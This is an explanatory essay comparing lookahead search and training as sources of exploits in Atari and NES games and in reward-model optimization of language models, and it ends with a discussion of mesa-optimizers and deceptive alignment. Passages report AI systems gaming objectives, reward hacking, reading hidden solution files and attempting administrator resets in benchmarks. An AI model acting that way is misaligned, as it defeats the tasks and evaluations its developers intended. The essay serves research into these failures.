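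The three-press game with buttons A and B, in which B, A, B earns nine points, shows both limits. Suppose a lookahead player can simulate only two presses. AA earns two points, AB and BA earn one, and BB earns none, so the player presses A and can no longer reach the exploit. A training program scores whole games, so it finds a table that plays B, A, B. Now suppose the game lasts 30 presses and only one exact sequence triggers the error. A random table would have a one in 2³⁰ chance of playing that sequence, or about one in 1.07 billion. Training would probably never find it unless part of the sequence earned points and guided the search towards the rest.

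### The cost of looking further ahead

Playfun's longest futures cover 800 frames, about 13 seconds of play. In the Q*bert experiment, a training game could last 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames, and only the total score mattered. Training could therefore favour a move that led to points up to 125 times further ahead than Playfun's longest futures reach.

The Q*bert bug earns about ten points per frame once the platforms start to blink, or about 8,000 points over 800 frames. A lookahead program that started just before the end of the level might well find it. If it started a minute earlier, every rollout would end before the blinking began, so nothing would favour the hops that put Coily in the right place.

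A search with a short horizon can also miss dangers. Murphy noted that playfun's longest futures must last longer than the delay between Mario's death and his reappearance, because the game's memory changes little until he reappears. He was unhappy that this meant choosing the maximum length with a particular game in mind.

The computation needed to search every possibility grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so one second of play has 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, possible sequences, according to Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. A program can try only a tiny fraction of these, and that fraction shrinks with every extra frame.

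Lookahead also needs save states or a substitute. A program can return to an earlier position in a deterministic game by replaying every input from the start, but this is slow. After one minute of play, replaying would add 3,600 frames to each rollout, which averages 425 frames on its own. Playfun runs 1,600 rollouts for each choice, so each choice would take about 6.4 million frames instead of 680,000. On a real console, which runs at 60 frames per second, playfun would need about 30 hours to choose a sixth of a second of play. The trained Q*bert network needs only the picture and a way to move the joystick.

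### Mario on the coin ledge

Mario's long stay on the dead-end ledge in World 1-2 looked like a horizon problem. The ledge's four coins earned points at once, while going back down brought Mario close to enemies and delayed any further progress. Staying also seemed to earn some reward, because the frame counter and the music position kept rising, and bugs in the game let the screen scroll a little without Mario advancing. Jumping against the wall was therefore a small exploit.

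Murphy added backtracking to playfun largely because of this ledge. Each time it backtracked, the program tried up to about 220 replacements for its recent moves. Some swapped left and right, which Murphy hoped would make Mario walk off the ledge, but it didn't work. Murphy wrote that backtracking was risky only if the objective was bad, and he assumed it was good.

But the objective was bad, because of the mistake in learnfun's weights. The faulty code didn't subtract a list's rank at the start of the recording, so the weight was simply the rank at the end. Two made-up lists show the effect:

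| List | Rank at start | Rank at end | Correct weight | Faulty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises during the recording | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Falls during the recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The second list fell while Murphy was making progress, yet the weights rewarded playfun for raising it again. A longer horizon would not have corrected this, because playfun would have scored the extra seconds with the same faulty weights.

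The last failed run had 50 futures instead of the usual 40, so too little search was probably not the main cause. After the correction got Mario off the ledge, Murphy concluded that simpler search strategies might be enough and that he should work on the lists instead. In some older versions, Mario had also got past the ledge, probably by luck, but then got stuck at a small pit further on.

### Planning in the Atari emulator

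Researchers used lookahead on Atari games several years before the Freiburg group trained its Q*bert network. Bellemare and colleagues built save and restore commands into their Atari software and tested two planners, which are programs that choose each action by simulating what could follow.

The first planner used breadth-first search, which tries every action, then every sequence of two actions, then every sequence of three, and so on. Each action lasted five frames, so four actions covered a third of a second, and there are 18⁴ = 104,976 sequences of that length. The planner could search only about that far ahead, which was enough to collect nearby points and avoid immediate death but little else.

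The second planner, UCT, spends more of its simulations on moves that have gone well. At each point in its tree of possible moves, it picks the action with the highest value of

average return + 0.1 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of times it has visited that point and n is the number of times it has tried the action there. Suppose N is 100. One action has an average return of 1.00 after 60 tries, and another has 0.95 after four. The formula gives 1.03 for the first and 1.06 for the second, so UCT tries the second again in case its low average was bad luck. The planner ran 500 simulations for each action, looked up to 300 frames ahead, or five seconds, and took about 15 seconds to decide.

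UCT had the best score in 45 of 55 games, but it failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer has to cross a room full of hazards to earn the first points. If every simulation returns zero, the averages are all equal, so the formula spreads the attempts evenly. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, UCT averaged only 0.4 points, while a program that repeated one action 95 percent of the time averaged 22.5.

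In *Classical Planning with Simulators*, Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015) tried a different way to look further ahead. Their width-based search drops any simulated position that contains nothing new and uses the saved computation to search deeper. In its simplest form, it keeps a position only if at least one of the console's 128 bytes has a value not yet seen for that byte in that search. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search can keep at most 128 × 256 = 32,768 positions, however many action sequences lead to them.

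*Planning for Novelty* (Lipovetzky, 2021) reports that this method beat UCT in 31 of 54 games and lost in 19. A later version, which preferred positions with higher scores, won 44 of 53. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (2021) describes a planner that, when no reward is in reach, breaks ties by taking the action followed by the most simulated positions.

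The novelty rule probably affects which bugs the search can find. A bug that puts a previously unseen value into memory would count as new, so the search would keep it. The search could discard a bug that depends on an unusual combination of ordinary values, because it would already have seen each value separately.

### Did the planners find exploits?

Bellemare and colleagues don't report any bugs that their planners used, and their scores suggest that UCT did not rely on the one in Q*bert. UCT averaged 17,343 points over ten games of up to five minutes. If it had triggered the bug one minute into every game, it would have scored about 144,000 points in the remaining four minutes. The scores are less informative for other games. UCT averaged 290,700 points in Asterix, where the best learning program scored 987, but the score alone doesn't show whether UCT played as the game's designers intended.

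They do describe one exploit, which a much simpler search found. For comparison, they tried repeating each of the 18 actions for a whole game and kept the best score. This is a search over players, so it is in effect a very small form of training. In three games, the best of these players avoided losing points by doing nothing. In Tennis, a player can stall forever by never serving, so the researchers gave their software a way to end a game after a fixed number of frames.

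| Game | Doing nothing | Best learning program | Breadth-first search | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.0 | −0.1 | −23.8 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | 0.0 | −13.1 | −18.5 | 24.0 |
| Journey Escape | 0 | −8,441 | 1,327 | 7,683 |

Refusing to play helps only when playing would score worse, as with the Tetris pause. With five seconds of lookahead, UCT played all three games well enough to finish above zero, so doing nothing would have scored worse. Breadth-first search lost heavily in Tennis, probably because it looked only a third of a second ahead, which is too short for a serve to lead to a lost point. That horizon was also too short for it to find the exploit.

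### What training has to come across

An evolution strategy can only favour something that a variant has already done. Suppose a variant has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a certain bug in its game. A thousand rounds of training contain about 800,000 games, so the chance that at least one variant triggers the bug is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent. If the chance per game is one in a hundred million, the overall chance falls to 0.8 percent.

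In Seaquest and Enduro, training got stuck on a poor strategy because the better one was too different from it. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of air. In Enduro, a driving game, the network accelerated, kept to the middle of the road and bounced back whenever it hit a car in front.

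Five times as much training barely raised the best scores, from 1,188 to 1,203 in Seaquest and from 85 to 87 in Enduro. The other two Enduro runs mostly caught up, finishing at 77 and 69, which suggests that all three were settling into much the same routine.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues call these routines local optima, meaning that small changes to the network lower the score even though a very different network would do much better. They think evolution strategies rarely escape them because the routines are easy to reach and already score far more than random play. To survive in Seaquest, a player has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before the air runs out. A variant that did only one of these would probably gain little and spend less time firing, so it would rank below variants that stayed at the bottom.

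The same barrier can keep training from finding an exploit. In Q*bert, training already rewarded networks for colouring the pyramid, which brought them to the end of the first level, where the bug occurs. If reaching the bug had required a long detour that earned no reward, training would have discarded the variants that started on it.

### Go-Explore and the treasure room curse

In Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next. Training usually explores by randomly changing some of the player's actions, which can stop it from returning to the most promising place it has reached. If getting there takes 200 correct decisions and each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the player arrives only 13 percent of the time. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this derailment in *Go-Explore* (2019).

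Their program avoids it by using save states. Its first phase contains no neural network and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored position, favouring those that the search has rarely visited or that have recently led somewhere new.
2. Restore the game to that position.
3. Make up to 100 random decisions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. Store any position that looks new. If it matches a stored one, keep the route with the higher score, or the shorter route if the scores are equal.

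The program checks whether a position is new by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 blocks in a few shades of grey and comparing the result with the shrunken screens already stored.

Each burst of random play lasts at most 400 frames, half as long as playfun's longest future. But the program can start a new burst from the end of any earlier one, so it can build a route of any length out of short pieces. It also stores new positions whether or not they improve the score, so it can explore without points to guide it. In *First return, then explore*, a later version of this search exceeded human scores in all 55 Atari games tested.

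In the 2019 experiment, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level ends in a treasure room full of gems worth 1,000 points each. Normally, the game moves the player to the next level after a while. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, and new gems keep appearing as long as the player stays. Players call the bug the "treasure room curse", and the Atari Compendium had already listed it. In 51 of the 57 runs, the highest-scoring route used the bug.

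Step 4 helps to explain why the exploit took over so completely. Once a route had triggered the curse, each further gem raised its score, and the program replaced the lower-scoring routes to matching positions. One lucky burst was enough because the save state preserved the result exactly. In Q*bert, by contrast, the evolution strategy could only add part of a lucky variant's noise to the next network.

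Ecoffet and colleagues didn't want the bug to inflate their scores, so they removed the routes that used it before they trained a network. Their filter discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the run's archive. This works because a player under the curse can never leave the treasure room. For example, if one route has 100,000 points but is still in the first treasure room, and another has 40,000 points but has reached level 2, the filter keeps only the second.

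Another version of the search described positions by level, room, location and keys instead of by a shrunken picture, and preferred positions on the highest level reached so far. None of its highest-scoring routes used the curse, although the bug and the scoring were unchanged. The search spent less time in old treasure rooms, and completing many levels earned more than staying in one. This version's average score was 148,220, compared with 57,439 for the original.

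This kind of search can also find bugs without any score. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) used it to look for places on a game map that players should not be able to reach. The program favoured positions that it had rarely visited or that were close to places it had not yet reached, and the researchers compared the results with the game's own map of walkable areas. On a small map, the program consistently found both bugs the researchers had planted: a wall that players could climb and then fall off, and a solid block they could enter.

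### The key loop and how researchers blocked it

A different search with save states found the other Montezuma's Revenge bug, in which the player trades a key for points by jumping from a rope onto the skull's platform. Zakaria Mhammedi and James Cohan of Google Research describe the search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their program runs 128 copies of the game in four groups and plays each copy at random for 3 to 20 decisions. If the player dies in one copy, the program replaces that copy with a clone of the group's highest-scoring surviving copy. If several are tied, it clones the one in the least familiar position.

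| Search | Length of one trial | Where it starts | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playfun | 50–800 frames | Current position | Most of its 40 futures |
| UCT | Up to 300 frames | Current position | The tree below the chosen action |
| Q*bert training | Up to 100,000 frames | Start of the game | A blend of 50 variants |
| Go-Explore, first phase | Up to 400 frames | Any stored position | The best route to each position |
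| Mhammedi and Cohan's search | 12–80 frames | The copy's latest position, or a winner's | Surviving copies and their histories |

Cloning can make up for very short trials. Mhammedi and Cohan illustrate this with an imaginary maze. At every step along the correct path, half of the copies take a wrong turn. Every copy on the correct path survives the next step, while only a third of those that have gone wrong do. The program then clones survivors at random to replace the dead. If x is the share of copies on the correct path, the share after the next step is

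(x / 2) ÷ (x + (1 − x) / 3) = 3x / (2 + 4x).

Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, 3/8, 9/28 and so on, never falling below 1/4. With 128 copies, about 32 would still be on the correct path at any depth, while the number of positions a breadth-first search would have to examine doubles with each level. The calculation depends on wrong turns killing the player quickly. The coin ledge in Super Mario Bros. was a wrong turn where Mario could survive until time ran out, so selecting for survival alone would not have eliminated it.

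Ranking copies by points also made the program vulnerable to the key loop, because any copy that kept fetching new keys and trading them in the middle room would move ahead. Whenever the best copy in a group has fewer points than the overall winner, the program resets the whole group to the winner's position. One copy's discovery could therefore bring all 128 copies into the loop and keep them on the same level.

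To block the loop, Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that runs whenever a copy earns points:

1. Compare a 20 by 20 pixel patch of the screen with saved patches from the middle room.
2. If they match, look at the last four frames for a sudden movement in the area around the rope.
3. If there is one, treat the copy as dead.

The program then replaces that copy with a clone of the winner, so the points from the bug never count towards a later choice.

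Go-Explore's filter would not have been a reliable substitute. It works because a player under the treasure room curse can't reach the next level. But a player could go round the key loop ten times, then leave and finish the level, and the filter would keep that route. The new check, however, detects only one trick in one room, and the researchers could write it only after seeing that trick.

### Passing an exploit to a network

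The first phase of both projects produces routes, which are no use to a player that faces random delays. In the second phase, the researchers train a neural network on these routes with the backward algorithm. Training starts from a save state near the end of a route. Once the network scores at least as well from there as the route did, the researchers move the starting point a little earlier, and they repeat this until it reaches the beginning of the game. The finished network plays from the screen alone, without save states.

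A network could learn an exploit this way without having to find it. Suppose Ecoffet and colleagues had kept the routes that used the treasure room curse. Training would have begun with the curse already active and gems appearing, so the network would first have learned to collect them. It would then have practised the triggering moves from just before they were needed, with a large reward a few seconds away. It would not have had to reach the reward by accident, as some variant must in ordinary training. Because they filtered those routes out, nobody knows whether this would have worked.

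Some exploits that the search finds would probably not transfer to the network. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with what they call the "busy-highway problem", in which an imaginary player has to cross a busy road and could take a much longer but safe route over a bridge. In a deterministic game, the search can find a perfectly timed dash through the traffic, which it would prefer because it is shorter. The network would then train only on routes that include the dash, but no network could repeat it reliably once the timing varied. An exploit that needs exact timing could fail for the same reason, while one that leaves room for error could transfer.

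Training can also produce higher scores than the search did. The routes in the 2026 project averaged 98,249 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while the finished networks averaged 196,312. Some of the best networks moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a feature of the game, since some levels require the first room's key more than once. It is unclear whether this behavior came from the search's routes or developed in training.

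The check on the key loop was part of the search. The second phase, training, used only the game's own rewards, so a network that jumped from the rope with a key would apparently still have earned the points. Removing an exploit from the routes doesn't guarantee that the network won't learn it, because training is also a search and starts many games close to places where the exploit works.

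## What do direct comparisons of the two kinds of search show?

Nobody appears to have compared lookahead and training on the same game with the same flaw. The closest experiments, in games and with language models, suggest that either kind of search can exploit a weak objective. The quality of the objective seems to matter more than when the search happens, although training can move a program much further from its original behaviour.

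The two famous cases can't settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways:

| | Tetris pause | Q*bert bug |
|---|---|---|
| Game | NES Tetris | Atari Q*bert |
| Objective | Measures of progress inferred from Murphy's own play | The game's score |
| Input | The console's memory | Four screen images |
| Save states | Needed for every rollout | Not needed |
| Kind of flaw | An ordinary pause that the objective favoured | A programming bug that paid points |

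Only the save states have much to do with where the search took place. The objective could easily have been the same for both kinds of search, since Bellemare and colleagues' Atari planners looked ahead using the game's score. If Murphy's program had also used the score, a timer could not have made pausing look like progress.

The kind of flaw doesn't depend on the kind of search either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. The Tetris pause is closer to the first category and the Q*bert bug to the second. But playfun also used a real bug to make Mario stomp a Goomba from below, and a very small form of training found that a player can avoid losing at Tennis by never serving.

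### Switching MuZero's planning on and off

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, combines both kinds of search. It has no emulator to look ahead in, so it learns a model that predicts the rewards of possible moves. Before each move, it uses this model to simulate possible sequences of moves. A network selects which moves to try and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Training adjusts the network to match the lookahead's choices.

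Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched the lookahead on and off in three places: when it sets the choices for the network to imitate, when it picks moves in training games, and when it picks moves in the final test. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, a small version of Go and three simulated bodies that the program had to control. On their scale, 0 percent is the score of an untrained network and 100 percent is the score of the full program. These are the medians over ten training runs per task:

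| Choices to imitate | Moves in training games | Moves in the test | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Full lookahead | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| One step of lookahead | Full lookahead | Network | 66.7% |
| Full lookahead | Full lookahead | Network | 90.3% |
| Full lookahead | Full lookahead | Full lookahead | 100% |

Lookahead during training added about 44 points, and lookahead during the test added about 10. In a separate comparison that left out Go, lookahead during the test added 7.4 points. It helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed pendulum. In most of the tasks, the network had already learned nearly everything that lookahead could add during the test.

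More lookahead sometimes made play worse. When the researchers raised the number of simulated steps per move to 625, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal program's. They suspected that small errors in the learned model added up over long simulations. Replacing the model with an exact simulator gained only about two points.

Breadth-first search, which here took the move with the highest estimated value, did worst, and its scores collapsed even with the exact simulator. The network's estimates were probably least accurate for moves that it rarely made in training. Breadth-first search tries every move, including those, and picks whichever one the network overrates most. MuZero's usual search avoids most of them because it is guided by the network's policy. A trained policy can therefore protect a lookahead program from errors in its own objective.

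Hamrick and colleagues also tested lookahead on unfamiliar mazes in Mini PacMan, using players trained on 5, 10 or 100 other mazes. Lookahead with the learned model helped slightly. Lookahead with the exact simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the players still did much worse than players trained directly on the new mazes. MuZero evaluates positions in the new mazes with a network trained only on the earlier ones, whereas playfun reads its objective directly from the game's memory.

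The researchers recorded scores and did not measure exploits directly, so a player that used a bug to score points would have counted as stronger.

### One reward model, two ways to pursue it

Experiments with language models come closer to a controlled comparison, because both kinds of search can optimize the same flawed objective. That objective is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers at run time, and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores beforehand, to adjust the language model's parameters.

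Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two kinds of search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as an answer's true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used each method to seek answers that the smaller models scored highly. With both methods, true quality first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

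To measure how far each method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers that the new system gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, it follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n answers has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

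KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999 ≈ 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For n = 60,000, the largest number the researchers tried, it is only 10.0, so sixty times as many samples add about four nats.

If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the change in true quality:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. The second curve can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the second curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

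Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first curve. True quality then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It falls back to its starting level at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. A program that only samples would run out of computing time long before that. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the network that the last one produced. In these experiments, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

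Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Some of its changes to the network probably had nothing to do with the reward but still increased the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning is worse at the same divergence.

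Reinforcement learning and sampling looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning at first gained less true quality for the same score, but its true quality peaked higher. This is weak evidence that training exploits a reward model less than sampling does, because the researchers used mostly default settings for the training.

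In principle, sampling and training can give almost the same answers. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) came very close to this solution using best-of-n sampling, with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal at the same average score. Any large difference between sampling and training therefore comes from how training works in practice rather than from its objective.

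### When more samples make the answers worse

Khalaf and colleagues call the problem with best-of-n a winner's curse. The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Drawing more samples makes finding such an answer more likely.

They also set out to prove when this happens. Under their theorem, the average true quality can change direction at most once as n grows, whatever the true quality of each answer. That leaves four possibilities: it improves throughout, declines throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem's title describes reward hacking as inevitable, but the rise and fall is only one of these possibilities.

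The theorem is also too strong. Suppose the true quality of an answer at position u in the reward model's ranking is u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰. It rises over most of the ranking, drops near the top and partly recovers at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the average quality is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + ½ · n/(n + 100).

| Samples (n) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
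| Average true quality | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

This changes direction twice, even though it meets all of the theorem's conditions. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A single peak does follow if true quality rises and then falls once across the ranking, which may well be the usual case.

The mistake matters for their remedy, HedgeTune, which looks for the n at which true quality stops rising. In the example, it might pick the low point near n = 50 instead of the peak at n = 3. HedgeTune also needs true scores for a sample of answers, for instance from a better but more expensive judge.

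They had more success with a softer form of best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. In one test, they made the reward model wrong about only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, the softer method, tuned with the true scores, achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall on questions with right and wrong answers, so they didn't need a stand-in for true quality. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. Their remedy trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal values for typical answers. If the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, and the program subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first at the best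 n and then at n = 512:

| Questions | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Best-of-512 moves only about 5.2 nats from the original model, but on the hardest set it eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. A run-time search can do a lot of damage while staying close to the original model if its objective is bad enough. Ignoring the reward model altogether worked best on that set.

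The penalty clearly helped, although the paper claims that accuracy on GSM8K keeps improving with n and its own table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th. But it detects unfamiliar answers rather than wrong ones, so it could also reject a good but unusual answer.

### Is best-of-n a good method?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is optimal, mainly because they measure success differently. Audrey Huang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it is not, even with the right n, and proposed a version that penalises unlikely answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-n is optimal with the right n. Adam Block worked on both analyses and on the study of caution.

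Huang's group looked at average true quality and assumed that the reward model's scores are numerically close to the truth. Sriraman and Block looked at the win rate, meaning how often the chosen answer beats one from the original model, and assumed only that the reward model usually ranks pairs correctly. A method can have a high win rate and still lower average quality. If it improves 99 answers out of 100 by one point and makes the last one worse by 1,000, its win rate is 99 percent, but average quality falls by about nine points. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a reward model can rank pairs well without ensuring high average quality. Their result is therefore less reassuring where a rare exploit could do great damage.

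They agree with Huang's group that too large an n still leads to reward hacking. They propose another penalty on unlikely answers and prove that its guaranteed win rate doesn't get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider Huang's penalty too cautious in practice because it treats all unusual answers alike, including those the reward model has judged correctly.

The amount of preference data may matter more than the choice of method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true quality any method can gain:

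gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 percent, the second term is about 8.7 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 16,000 samples, and drawing more can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats.

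The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws from a bell curve is only a limited distance above the average. The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers they don't include, whereas real reward models generalise to new answers. Even so, the predicted pattern closely fitted the results of experiments with three sizes of reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no such clean relationship with the amount of data.

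The limit applies whether the search happens at run time or in training. But the experiments covered only best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the original answers, so they don't show how close reinforcement learning comes to the limit.

### Reasoning models in games with planted flaws

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Reinforcement learning gives them habits during training, and at run time they can consider several options, read files and try things out. An exploit could come from the training or from what the model does at run time. The run-time activity isn't always search in the strict sense, because a model may follow its first idea without comparing it with others.

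Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text versions of familiar games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the altered program completed any shorter guess with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, the program let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models could read the faulty code in a simulated file system, and in some games a hidden file contained the solution. Software recorded every use of a planted flaw, so the researchers didn't have to judge each case themselves.

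On average, the 12 models used the flaw at least once in 35 percent of three-game series with planted bugs and 13 percent of those with hidden solutions. Telling models not to exploit bugs lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

Most models used the flaws more when the game was harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Similarly, Playfun paused only when continuing to play was about to fail. Models would show this pattern whether they compared their options and found honest play unpromising or had learned in training to look through the files whenever they got stuck.

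The logs are most informative about the planted bugs. In several logs, a model reads the code, writes that short guesses reveal the secret word, and then decides to exploit the flaw. The researchers invented this flaw for their benchmark, so the model is unlikely to have practised exploiting it in training and almost certainly found the exploit at run time.

In longer runs, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could see their earlier games. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but after that they nearly always used it again. Their parameters hadn't changed, so the discovery must have carried over through the text of the earlier games. This is a little like playfun keeping a promising future in its pool.

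Another experiment tested whether models would use an exploit separately from whether they would search for one. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the Wordle solution every time the instructions told them where it was. When they had to find it themselves, they never read it because they didn't look for it.

We can't tell from the logs why a model opened a file or where the habit of reading source code came from. Roth and colleagues point out that the model may have been curious, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The written reasoning may also omit some of what determined the choice. The instructions mentioned the file system but didn't specify whether the solution files were off limits, so some models may not have been breaking any rule they were given.

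Models also find flaws that nobody planted. *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in games, had a software leak that its developers found after noticing that some models' reports were suspiciously well informed. Thirteen models had repeated the hidden name of the scenario in 20 to 62 percent of their attempts, and some had tried to reset the game through an administrator's route after failing. The developers then closed the leak.

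Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran an experiment with reasoning models that is the closest to the MuZero one. They varied training and run-time reasoning separately, mostly outside games. In four pairs of models, the version with further reinforcement learning exploited flaws 32 to 170 percent more often than the version it came from. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which were common in the training, than in other tasks.

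Allowing more reasoning at run time had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited flaws more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning, which suggests that some exploits don't require it.

Training mattered more than lookahead for MuZero, which researchers could test by turning the lookahead off and leaving the trained network as it was. The same conclusion is harder to draw for language models, because reinforcement learning also changes how they reason at run time, and some of the earlier versions couldn't complete the more complicated tasks well enough to exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training data, and they say they can't tell how much of the behaviour repeats exploits that training rewarded and how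 much comes from a general style of reasoning.

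## Does it matter for safety whether the exploiting program searched?

Whether a program searches during play has less effect on whether a harmful exploit can arise than on what happens when people try to stop it. A search that finished before play began was enough to produce the Q*bert exploit. But if people block an exploit, a program that is still searching can immediately look for another way to score, while a fixed policy has only the responses it learned in training.

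Researchers who discuss this don't agree on what an optimizer is. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail lists finding a definition among its core problems, because the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to optimize its surroundings.

### Optimizing and being optimized

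*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score high on an objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. The definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who considered possible designs for the cap and picked one that worked.

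By this definition, playfun is an optimizer, because it compares futures using weighted lists of memory addresses that it reads from a file. The evolution strategy that trained the Q*bert network is also an optimizer. The finished network is probably more like the bottle cap, since it has little room for a search and nobody has found an objective inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about trained networks that turn out to be optimizers themselves, which they call mesa-optimizers. They call the training process that produces such a network the base optimizer. Developers choose the base objective, such as the game score, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the network's own search uses.

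Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards light. One network searches for ways to get light, and another for ways to press the button. Both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them. They would behave differently only if the setup changed, for example if someone disconnected the lamp.

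A mesa-optimizer could be dangerous because its developers never intended it to search, and its search leads to extreme actions. It could also be dangerous because it searches for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptive alignment especially serious, in which the network learns to behave well during training although its own objective is different.

The Q*bert bug is a simpler kind of failure. The network raised the score, as the base objective required, but the score was a poor measure of playing well. Hubinger and colleagues call this the outer alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and what the developers want. The inner alignment problem is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, so it can't arise in a network without a mesa-objective.

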